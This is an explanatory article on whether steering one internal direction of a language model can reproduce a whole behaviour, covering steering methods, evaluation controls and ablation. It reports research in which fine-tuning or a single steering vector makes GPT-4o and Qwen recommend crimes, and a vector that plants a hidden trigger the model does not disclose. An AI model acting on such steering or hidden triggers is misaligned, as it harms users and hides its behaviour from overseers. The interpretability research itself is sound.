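# Whether steering one internal feature of a language model can reproduce a full behaviour

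## Steering a language model along one internal direction

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour without retraining it. While the model runs, a researcher adds a vector, which is a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity. This changes the text the model produces, which may become gloomier, for example, or switch to another language. Researchers use the method to control models and to test explanations of them. If a vector seems to represent a property, and adding it makes that property appear in the text, then the vector is probably related to how the model produces the property.

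It is harder to say how much of a behaviour one vector can produce. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o further on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for quick ways to make money, the model's suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The researchers could also make the original GPT-4o misbehave by adding a single vector at its middle layer. But the two models might misbehave in different ways. For example, one might recommend crimes but still answer factual questions correctly, while the other also gets facts wrong. Whether one added vector can make the original model misbehave in the same ways as the retrained one depends partly on what counts as "one vector", and researchers use the phrase for several different things.

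### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). The last step converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

Almost all current language models are transformers, and most work on steering relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running activation, the residual stream, which starts as the token's initial vector. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention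 layers carry information from earlier tokens' streams into the current one, while MLP layers, which consist of many simple units called neurons, work on each token separately. Whatever a layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a vector to the sum, just as an earlier layer does, and the later layers compute on the total.

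The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are vectors of length one that can point anywhere in the space.

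### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents features, meaning properties of the text such as its language or tone, as directions in activation space. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), reduced it to two claims. When several features are present, the activation contains the sum of their vectors, and when a feature is more intense, its vector is longer. If one direction stands for French and another for politeness, a text that is French at intensity 2 and polite at intensity 3 adds twice the French direction and three times the politeness direction to the activation.

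"Intensity" fits a feature like politeness, since a text can be more or less polite, but a text cannot be more or less about a particular person in the same sense. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests reading the length of an entity's vector as a measure of how relevant the context makes that entity to the next token. On this reading, tripling the vector would make the entity more salient, not triple the amount of something in the text.

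*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, because it allows for features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim becomes testable only when a researcher specifies the model, layer, feature and data. The choice of feature alone can change the result. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, a linear formula recovered whether a square held a black or a white stone only 62–75% of the time, but recovered whether it held "my" stone or "your" stone 99% of the time.

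Being able to read a feature from an activation does not show that the model uses that feature to produce its output. Steering tests whether it does. Even when steering succeeds, it supports a claim about features, which does not imply that a whole behaviour is a single feature. Giving malicious advice, for example, could draw on a dozen features.

### Adding and removing a component

Write h for an activation, r for a direction and a for the steering strength. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

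h' = h + a r

The dot product h·r, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, gives the activation's component along r. Ablation subtracts that component and nothing else:

h' = h − (h·r) r

As a two-dimensional example, let h = (3, 1), r = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 5. The component of h along r is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Steering adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and gives (6, 5), whose component along r is 7.6. Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose component along r is zero.

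Neither operation changes the part of h at right angles to r, which has length 1.8 throughout. But steering lengthens h from about 3.2 to about 7.8, and a transformer's layers rescale the stream to a standard size before computing on it. After rescaling, the part at right angles to r is only about 40% as large as it would have been without steering. This part holds everything else the stream contained, including what the prompt was about, so its reduction is a plausible reason why strong steering tends to produce rambling or irrelevant text.

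Researchers choose the steering strength relative to the size of ordinary activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) sets it to a fixed multiple of their average length. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues instead looked for the strongest intervention that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%.

The ablation formula assumes that the same vector, r, can be used both to measure a feature and to remove it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it out. Suppose the vectors representing "cat" and "happy" are not at right angles. The activation for a happy text without any cats then has a component along the cat direction. The model can still keep the features apart by reading "cat" with a different vector that is at right angles to "happy". But ablating the cat direction removes that component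 even though it came from "happy", and later layers may then read a negative value for "cat".

### Where directions come from

Arithmetic on internal vectors is older than the transformer. By 2013 researchers had noticed that subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI found a single "sentiment neuron" in a network trained to predict the text of product reviews. Its value tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. In 2023 Alexander Turner and colleagues brought the idea to transformers with a method called activation addition. They ran the model on two contrasting prompts, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote.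 Later that year Nina Panickssery and colleagues averaged such differences over many pairs of prompts and named the method contrastive activation addition.

The averaged version is an example of difference-in-means, the most common way to find a direction. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, used it for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. They used 340 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the corrigible answer and the other with the letter of the alternative. They recorded the residual stream at that letter, subtracted the alternative's activation from the corrigible answer's, and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The letters were assigned at random so that the difference between "A" and "B" would cancel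 out. If the average activation is (4, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 1) without it, the difference is (3, 4), which is five times the direction (0.6, 0.8) used above. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) averages over all the tokens of a response instead of using a single letter, which will generally give a somewhat different vector for the same behaviour.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies directions without any examples of a behaviour. It is a network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes coefficients f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), where σ sets most of them to zero and keeps the rest positive. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary entry, and a researcher can steer with any of them, but choosing which to use is difficult. The SAE that Wang,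 Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4o has 2.1 million entries. They shortlisted 1,000 whose activity had risen after the training on bad advice, steered with each, and kept the ten that controlled misbehaviour most strongly.

Researchers can also train a vector directly. They freeze the model's weights and use gradient descent, the standard training procedure, to adjust only the vector's entries so that the desired outputs become more likely.

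Each neuron in an MLP layer has its own direction. The neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the product back to the stream. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) studied steering along these output vectors. According to Liu, this can control a behaviour only if the dose that triggers the behaviour is smaller than the dose at which the text collapses.

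All four kinds of vector get called "one feature", but different things determine them. A difference-in-means vector contains whatever differed on average between two sets of examples, including accidental differences such as length if the examples with the behaviour happened to be longer. An SAE entry is learned because it helps to rebuild many activations using only a few entries at a time. A neuron's output vector is part of the model's weights, whether or not it matches any concept. Gradient descent finds a vector that works, but there may be many of those. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The paper describes training vectors that made the model treat a codename such as "City 12345" as a real city, or a random string as a particular mathematical function. The obvious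 candidate for such a vector is the average activation for the real concept minus the activation for the codename, and it worked well in early layers. The trained vectors also worked well there, but they pointed in a very different direction, and training runs that differed only in their random starting point produced vectors that had little in common with each other. A successful vector is therefore weak evidence that the model has one special direction for the concept.

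### Why an SAE can misdescribe a steering vector

Mayne and colleagues fed their corrigibility steering vector, taken from layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B, to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to see which dictionary entries it activated. They then repeated the procedure with a vector of zeros, and the two lists of active entries were nearly identical. Entry 4888 came first in both, at 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and entry 15603 came second, at 36.34 and 35.94. Almost all of the activation came from the SAE's constant term, b_enc.

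Ordinary activations contain a large default part whatever the text is about, and the constant term offsets it. Subtracting one set of activations from another to make a steering vector removes this default part, so the constant term has nothing to offset. Steering vectors are also much shorter than activations, but scaling them up does not help because the default part is still missing.

A separate problem is that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) cannot represent negative coefficients. A steering vector computed as the difference between two averages should contain some features with negative coefficients. Of the entries that were active on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behaviour, so an accurate description of the vector would need negative coefficients for about half of them. The SAE sets these to zero. It can also produce spurious positive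 coefficients. For example, entry 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts, so the steering vector points away from it. Entry 3517 points in nearly the opposite direction to entry 14004, so the SAE listed it as active even though it rarely responded to either kind of prompt.

Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on the two sets of activations separately and then subtracting the results, though they had not yet tested this. Their figures suggest that a vector that is geometrically one direction can raise and lower many dictionary entries at once.

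### One layer, all layers, or a vector for each layer

A researcher also has to choose where to add the vector. The simplest choice is a single layer, after which the vector stays in the residual stream and is passed to later layers. The effect can depend on which layer is chosen. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a vector that made the model Qwen3.5-27B misbehave had almost no such effect at layers 24 and 25.

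Researchers can also add the same vector at every layer. All layers share one stream, so a direction found at one layer is also defined at the others, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) treats directions as global in this sense. However, the additions accumulate, so a strength of 5 at ten layers adds a total of 50 to the stream if nothing cancels it. Acting at every layer makes more sense for ablation, because a later layer can write back the component that the researcher removed earlier.

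Many methods instead compute a different vector for each layer. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* builds a separate difference-in-means vector at each layer, and *First-Order Steering* (2026) can derive one for every layer that an earlier round of fine-tuning modified. In a model with 96 layers, this could mean 96 directions, each of which may have a different effect. Applying one vector at a single layer, or the same vector at all layers, uses a single direction, but applying a separate vector at each layer does not. If a set of separate vectors reproduces a behaviour, that does not show that one direction could.

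### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a chosen set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers in its matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices B and A whose product BA is added to W. The number of columns in B is the adapter's rank. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains a million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has only 2,000.

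In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column b and A a single row c. For a token whose input to the matrix is x, the adapter adds (c·x) b to the output. If c = (1, −1), for example, the adapter adds 2b when x = (3, 1), −2b when x = (1, 3), and nothing when x = (2, 2). If the matrix writes into the residual stream, this is steering along b with a strength that varies from token to token. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as conditional steering, in which A detects a pattern and B supplies the direction. An adapter of higher rank is a sum of several such terms.

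Ordinary steering has no detector and adds the same vector at every token. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) hypothesises that this limits what steering can achieve. For some tasks the limit does not matter. Wang, Engels and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 adapters at a single layer, which could have added vectors in 64 independent directions. They checked 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage, and found that nearly all the additions lay along one line. A single vector trained in place of the adapters did as well or better at making the model identify its own risk preference, name the city behind a codename, or describe a function it had been shown only through examples. If fine-tuning on bad advice works in a similar way, a single vector could in principle reproduce its effect.

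The same researchers found that a constant vector can even produce conditional behaviour. They trained one to make the model choose risky options when a trigger phrase was present and safe options otherwise. They added it at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, and the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the task. The vector seems to change which earlier tokens the attention layers draw on from the last position, because restoring the original attention queries there removed the trigger's effect. The model did not report having a trigger when asked, and a model with LoRA adapters failed that test too.

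## How to test whether one direction reproduces a whole behaviour

To judge how much of a behaviour steering reproduces, a researcher needs a reference condition to compare it with. This is the ordinary way of getting the behaviour, which may be a prompt, a set of examples or fine-tuning. For the misbehaving GPT-4o described above, the reference condition is the fine-tuning on bad advice.

A full reproduction matches the reference condition in five respects. The steered model shows the behaviour at the same rate and on the same range of prompts, including prompts unlike the examples used to derive the vector. It produces the same kinds of output in similar proportions. The behaviour appears under the same conditions, so if the fine-tuned model misbehaves only after a trigger phrase, the steered model does too. Steering also has no side effects that the reference condition lacks. A steered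 model that recommends crimes as often as the fine-tuned one fails this last test if it has lost the fine-tuned model's ability to multiply.

### The recovered share

The simplest of these comparisons is between rates:

recovered share = (steered rate − baseline rate) / (reference rate − baseline rate)

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers 5% of the time, the fine-tuned model 45% and the steered model 25%. The recovered share is (25 − 5) / (45 − 5) = 0.5, so steering produced half the increase that fine-tuning did. A share of 0 means steering did not change the rate of harmful answers, and a share of 1 means it matched the fine-tuned model's rate.

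The overall recovered share can be misleading when there are several kinds of output. Suppose fine-tuning adds 40 harmful answers per 100, of which 20 are criminal suggestions and 20 are dangerous medical advice, while steering adds 20, all of them criminal suggestions. The overall share is 0.5, but the share is 1 for criminal suggestions and 0 for medical advice. Calculating the share separately for each kind of output avoids this problem.

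A weak reference condition can inflate the recovered share. If the reference were a prompt that raised harmful answers only to 10%, the same steered model would have a share of (25 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 4, mostly because the prompt was poor. The share would also be unstable, because with 100 answers a true rate of 10% could easily come out as 7% or 13%, which would make the share 10 or 2.5. The three rates are therefore worth reporting alongside the share, and the reference should be the strongest ordinary method available.

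### Sweeping the strength and testing on new prompts

How often a steered model shows the behaviour depends on the steering strength, so researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best. A very strong vector can produce rambling text that still scores well, so they need some limit on damage, such as a coherence floor, which is a minimum share of answers that must remain fluent and relevant to the prompt. They also need to take the final measurement on new prompts, because the chosen strength may have scored well partly by happening to suit the prompts used in the search.

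Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, took both precautions with contrastive activation addition, but set the limit on lost ability instead of incoherence. The study covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour, and the score was the probability that the model gave to that answer. Raj built each vector from one set of questions, chose the layer with a second set, and at that layer tried four strengths towards the behaviour and four away from it. Raj rejected any strength that might lower the score on any of three general tests (academic knowledge, science and common sense) by more than a set number of percentage points, judging by the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval. Raj then tested the best remaining strength, unchanged,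 on new questions.

The average behavioural gain was almost the same on the new questions (0.124) as in the search (0.125), or about 12 percentage points. The limit on lost ability was harder to meet. With a limit of 1 point, no strength other than zero qualified in 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, and only 9 of the remaining 24 kept their gain and stayed within the limit on new data. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Raj cautions that the poor result at 1 point may partly reflect wide confidence intervals.

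These gains are measured only against the unsteered model. Without a reference condition, such as prompting, we can't calculate what share of the behaviour steering recovers. A prompt might have moved the same probabilities by 15 points or by 60.

New questions of the same type are also a fairly easy test of how widely a vector works. Raj built some sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and others from questions about natural language processing, and tested each on the other subject. Among the nine vectors with a clear gain on their own subject, the median one kept 46.5% of that gain on the other. Steering was harder still in open-ended answers, which a judge model rated from 0 to 4 for each behaviour. Average sycophancy moved as intended, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with the vector subtracted and 2.77 with it added. Refusal fell from 2.62 to 2.25 with the vector subtracted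 but did not rise with it added (2.51). Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether the vector was added or subtracted, which looks more like general disturbance than control.

Averages can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. According to *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), Tan and colleagues found some concepts to be "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector had the opposite of the intended effect.

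A good test set also includes cases where nothing should change. Raj's limit applied to only three tests, so ability could still fall elsewhere. At the 3-point limit, accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, though the drop was statistically significant in only 14 of 56 conditions. A claim that steering has no side effects therefore covers only the abilities tested.

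### Comparing the vector with controls

Almost any large vector disturbs a model, and the disturbance alone may change the score. Raj compared the real vectors with three kinds of control at 109 frozen settings:

- **Norm-matched** controls point in random directions and have the same length as the real vector.
- **Label-shuffled** controls use the same pairs of examples, but for about half of the pairs, chosen at random, they swap which answer counts as showing the behaviour.
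- **Disruption-matched** controls are random directions scaled until they change the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Two vectors of equal length can differ a great deal in this respect.

The real vectors had a mean gain of 0.124. All three kinds of control had means near zero, between −0.011 and 0.014 for individual models.

The result for label-shuffled controls is weaker than the means suggest. Raj drew 20 of them at each setting, and the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of theirs at only 72.5% of settings. A likely reason, given by Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) in *SteerCheck*, is that shuffling often leaves much of the real direction in place. For example, if the activations in three pairs differ by (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), the average difference is (3, 0). Reversing the third pair changes the average to (1, 0), which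 becomes the real vector again when scaled to the original length. Reversing the other two pairs instead gives the exact opposite vector after the same scaling. Across many shuffles the positive and negative effects cancel, so the mean can be near zero even though some controls work as well as the real vector.

Luo and colleagues compared a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic with shuffled and random controls. They measured how closely directions aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A quarter of the 320 shuffled controls had a similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, all with similarities above 0.80. None of 320 random directions matched the real vector's effect, but they produced 26.5% of it on average. Directions with a similarity of only about 0.3 produced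 73%. Outperforming random directions therefore shows that direction matters, but it doesn't rule out that many other directions would work nearly as well.

SteerCheck is an audit procedure built around these problems. It has six steps:

1. Fix a level of disturbance in advance, measured as the change in next-token probabilities on neutral prompts.
2. Scale the real vector and every control to that level without looking at their effect on the behaviour.
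3. Record each control's similarity to the real vector alongside its effect.
4. For shuffled controls, report how much of the real direction they retain.
5. Test several claims separately for each model and layer: whether the score rises, whether the vector beats its controls, whether reversing the vector reverses the effect, and whether the model's actual choices change.
6. Before concluding that a vector fails, find out how strong an effect the test can detect.

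Luo and colleagues fixed their pass marks before seeing the results. They used three kinds of control: random directions, shuffled directions, and directions drawn from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The sycophancy vector failed the full audit. Its average effect beat the first and third kinds of control but narrowly missed the pass mark against the shuffled directions. It also failed a second requirement, based on the prompts where it did worst, against all three kinds, although Luo and colleagues had not established how sensitive that requirement was. The standard is attainable, since a vector for continuing English text in French passed the full audit in both models they tried.

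They also asked each factual question twice, once with a user who believed a wrong answer and once with a user who was right. In three of four comparisons, the vector helped when the user was wrong and did harm when the user was right, which suggests that it makes the model disagree with users in general. Three human raters then assessed free-text answers. When the user was mistaken, steering raised the rate of correct facts by 17 percentage points in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but by less than 2 in Qwen3-14B. An automatic judge could not replace the raters because its agreement with them scored 0.56, below the 0.80 that Luo and colleagues had required.

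### Why steering and ablation can disagree

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction in an 80-layer model that was sufficient to produce a failure called derailing, but only partly necessary for it. Steering along the direction caused derailing. Ablating it at all 80 layers removed most of the derailing, but something else sustained the rest. Derailed answers fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 with a direction fitted to one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 with a direction fitted to the other half. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed answers.

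In such cases, another component may be acting as a backup. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another increased its effect and compensated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are separate units within attention layers, play a large part in writing the name. The model's preference for the correct name over the other is 2.57 in log-odds. Ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. This small change doesn't show that the three heads hardly matter, since ablating them together with the eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

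Gong and colleagues find backup heads by ablating each remaining head twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and ranking the heads by how much more damage the second ablation does. This method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

Researchers disagree about how this compensation works. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across ordinary text but described it as imperfect and noisy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups do not switch on. They propose that some components always oppose the main signal, and that removing the signal also removes the opposition. They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false, by gradually turning down the one or two neurons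 that carried just over half of the signal. A component that switched on would stay flat and then jump, but 68 of 81 later components changed roughly in a straight line, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. The 81 were selected for promoting or suppressing words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Their account also implies that ablation is a poorly controlled dose, because setting a neuron to zero removes different amounts of its signal on different prompts.

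Under either explanation, a behaviour that survives ablation may still depend on the ablated part in the intact model. These experiments removed heads and neurons, whereas steering research usually ablates a direction from the whole residual stream. Ablating the direction at every layer also blocks any backup that writes along it, but not a backup that uses a different direction.

Steering can also produce a behaviour even when ablating the same direction doesn't affect it, because the added vector can bypass the behaviour's normal cause.

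### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) constructs a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first unit plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output is therefore always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second unit is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

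For an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Adding 2 to the second unit gives (1, 2, 1) and an output of 5. Ablating the second unit instead has no effect because it is already zero. The direction along that unit is therefore sufficient to change the output, even though it plays no part in how the network normally works.

Makelov and colleagues studied a subtler case in activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with the component from a different input. Suppose the direction is r = (1, 1, 0)/√2, halfway between the first and second units, and we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The activations (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1) have components 5/√2 and 1/√2 along r, so the patch adds (4/√2) r = (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

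This is the right output for an input of 5, although the third unit still holds 1. The first unit supplied the information about the input, and the normally dormant second unit passed it to the output. Patching along either unit alone would have changed nothing. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the direction seems to carry the variable, but the network never used it that way. Ablation does not expose the illusion either. Removing the component along r from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and drops the output to 0, so the direction appears necessary as well as sufficient.

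To check for an illusion, Makelov and colleagues propose splitting the direction into a part that cannot affect later computation and a remainder, then patching along the remainder alone. In the small network, the remainder is the second unit, and patching along it has no effect. If the effect had remained, that would have been evidence against an illusion.

They found a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the same kind of sentence about two names. They trained a direction among the neurons of one MLP layer so that patching along it made the model behave as if the names had swapped places. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% once they removed the part that later layers cannot read. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. For a direction in the residual stream, the removal made much less difference, with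 the reduction falling from 140.7% to 127.5%. MLP layers are particularly prone to the problem because they have more neurons than output dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, each one has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream with 768 dimensions, so later layers cannot read at least three quarters of the neuron space.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the small network depend on the coordinates used, and that r would be the direction that carries the signal after a suitable rotation. In a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. Other researchers have replied that effects obtained this way can still be meaningful.

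Patching the entire residual stream reduced the preference by 123.6%, less than patching one direction within it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. The effects of parts at right angles to one another add up approximately to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together partly offset it.

Suppose the activations for two inputs differ by (1, 0), and the output rises by the sum of the changes in both coordinates. Replacing the whole first activation with the second raises the output by 1. Patching only along the direction midway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) adds about (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by about 1.21. The patch has a larger effect than the full replacement because it also changes the second coordinate, which was the same for both inputs.

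Training a single direction to maximise its effect tends to produce one with a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions in the activation just before the output in fourteen models. The direction had the larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and the median ratio between the two effects ranged from 1.6 to 3 across models. The excess came mostly from the training objective, since directions trained to match the effect of replacing the whole activation differed from it by a median of 3%.

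They recommend that researchers first measure the effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place, then report the trained direction's effect as a ratio to that effect and attribute any excess to the training. If replacing the whole activation has no effect, success with the direction is not evidence that the model uses that place. The check detects the problem with the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small. It misses the illusion in the three-unit network, where patching the direction and replacing the whole activation both give 5, so it can supplement the check by Makelov and colleagues but not replace it.

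### Whether steering recreates the model's own activations

Successful steering might put the model into the state it normally reaches when it performs the task, or it might produce the same output by some other means. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tried to distinguish these two possibilities.

The researchers began with an edit that does change the model's state. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. One bit of the state depended on the order of the moves, so the model could not work it out by counting them. The researchers changed the internal representation of this bit at one token and left the written text unchanged. If the model computes from the internal value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set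 of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. Changing the next move changed the result to match, so the edit was not just pushing the model towards a fixed answer. One direction was enough to represent the bit under one set of rules, but the other set required two.

They then studied function vectors, which are steering vectors that each represent a task. To make one for translation into Spanish, researchers write prompts with ten worked examples, such as "dog" with "perro" and "cat" with "gato", followed by a word to translate. They also write shuffled versions that pair "dog" with "gato", so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then copy attention heads' outputs from correct prompts into shuffled ones and select the heads that most improve the answers. The function vector is the average output of these heads at the last token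 over many correct prompts (45 in this study). Adding it to a shuffled prompt can restore the translation.

A function vector for the move-tracking model produced the intended next state 64% of the time, not far below the 80% from the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace where the direct edit had worked, so the two interventions got similar results by making quite different changes.

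For the main comparison, Shih and colleagues chose one setting per model in which steering worked well: converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B. Each test used 64 new shuffled prompts. Their reference intervention replaced the last token's activation with the one from the matching correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This made the model prefer the target answer on all 64 prompts. They scored every other intervention by a recovered share based on log-probabilities instead of rates, which is how much the intervention raised the target answer's log-probability relative to an alternative, divided by the reference's increase.

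| Intervention at the chosen layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, this layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Prompt's own natural change, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
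| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts. If the function vector worked by recreating the model's own activation, copying in that activation should also work, and so should scaling the vector to the size of the natural change. Neither had much effect. At its usual strength, the function vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. At that strength it recovered 82% of the reference gain in Llama, so steering can come close to the reference result without reproducing the activation behind it.

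The last four rows compare vectors of equal length. Llama responded only to the function vector for the right task. In Qwen, the function vector for another task did slightly better than the correct one, so the correct vector's success in Qwen is weak evidence that it represents the past tense.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it again at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the added vector into a state of its own, the effect would have outlasted the subtraction. For all fourteen vectors, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at layer 22 or later in Qwen and 18 or later in Llama. The researchers also assigned the answers to arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, the models mostly followed the new assignment. The effect of steering did not switch with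 it, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

The main comparison covers only one task and one layer in each model, both chosen because steering worked there. Copying the natural activation at a single token may also be an unfair test, because the earlier tokens still come from the shuffled prompt and the model may represent the task across several tokens or layers. The results are evidence against the simple account that steering restores one activation at one place, but they do not rule out accounts in which it restores a pattern spread across several tokens or layers.

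Shih and colleagues arrange the possible conclusions from such experiments in order of strength:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The edit changes the answer directly | The answer changes when the edit comes at the very end of the network |
| Later computation responds to the edit | Behaviour changes when the edit comes before later layers |
| The edit changes a state the model computes from | After an edit to a different value, the result follows the known rule for whichever operation comes next |

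An ordinary steering experiment supports the middle claim. The strongest claim needs a rule that gives the correct result for every edited value, and Shih and colleagues had no such rule even for translation. Sycophancy and malicious advice are even less well defined. But the five requirements above for a full reproduction all concern what the model writes, so meeting them does not depend on the strongest claim.

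## Topics and output languages

Bringing up a particular subject and answering in a particular language are two of the simplest behaviours to steer. Both are easy to recognise in the output, and an ordinary instruction can produce either one, so steered output can always be judged against instructed output.

### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, to the public for 24 hours. Its researchers had trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle of the model and found a feature that was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. For the demonstration they fixed this feature at a high value regardless of the topic. The model then brought the bridge into answers on almost any subject. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It sometimes answered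 as if it were the bridge.

Researchers call this kind of intervention clamping. If the SAE gives an entry the coefficient f at some token, and the entry's direction is d, then clamping it to the value α changes the activation to

h' = h + (α − f) d

Clamping is steering with a strength that depends on the entry's current coefficient. With α = 10, it adds 10d at a token where the entry is inactive, but only 6d where the coefficient is already 4. In the research behind the demonstration, Anthropic clamped entries to roughly five to ten times their highest value on ordinary text, so no normal passage about the bridge would have put the model in the same state.

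Steering made the model fixate on the bridge. An unsteered model mentions the Golden Gate Bridge when it is relevant, describes it as something separate from itself and moves on. Golden Gate Claude talked about the right subject but brought it up even when it was irrelevant. A fairer comparison would be with a model prompted to mention the bridge in every answer, which the demonstration did not include.

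### The Eiffel Tower replication

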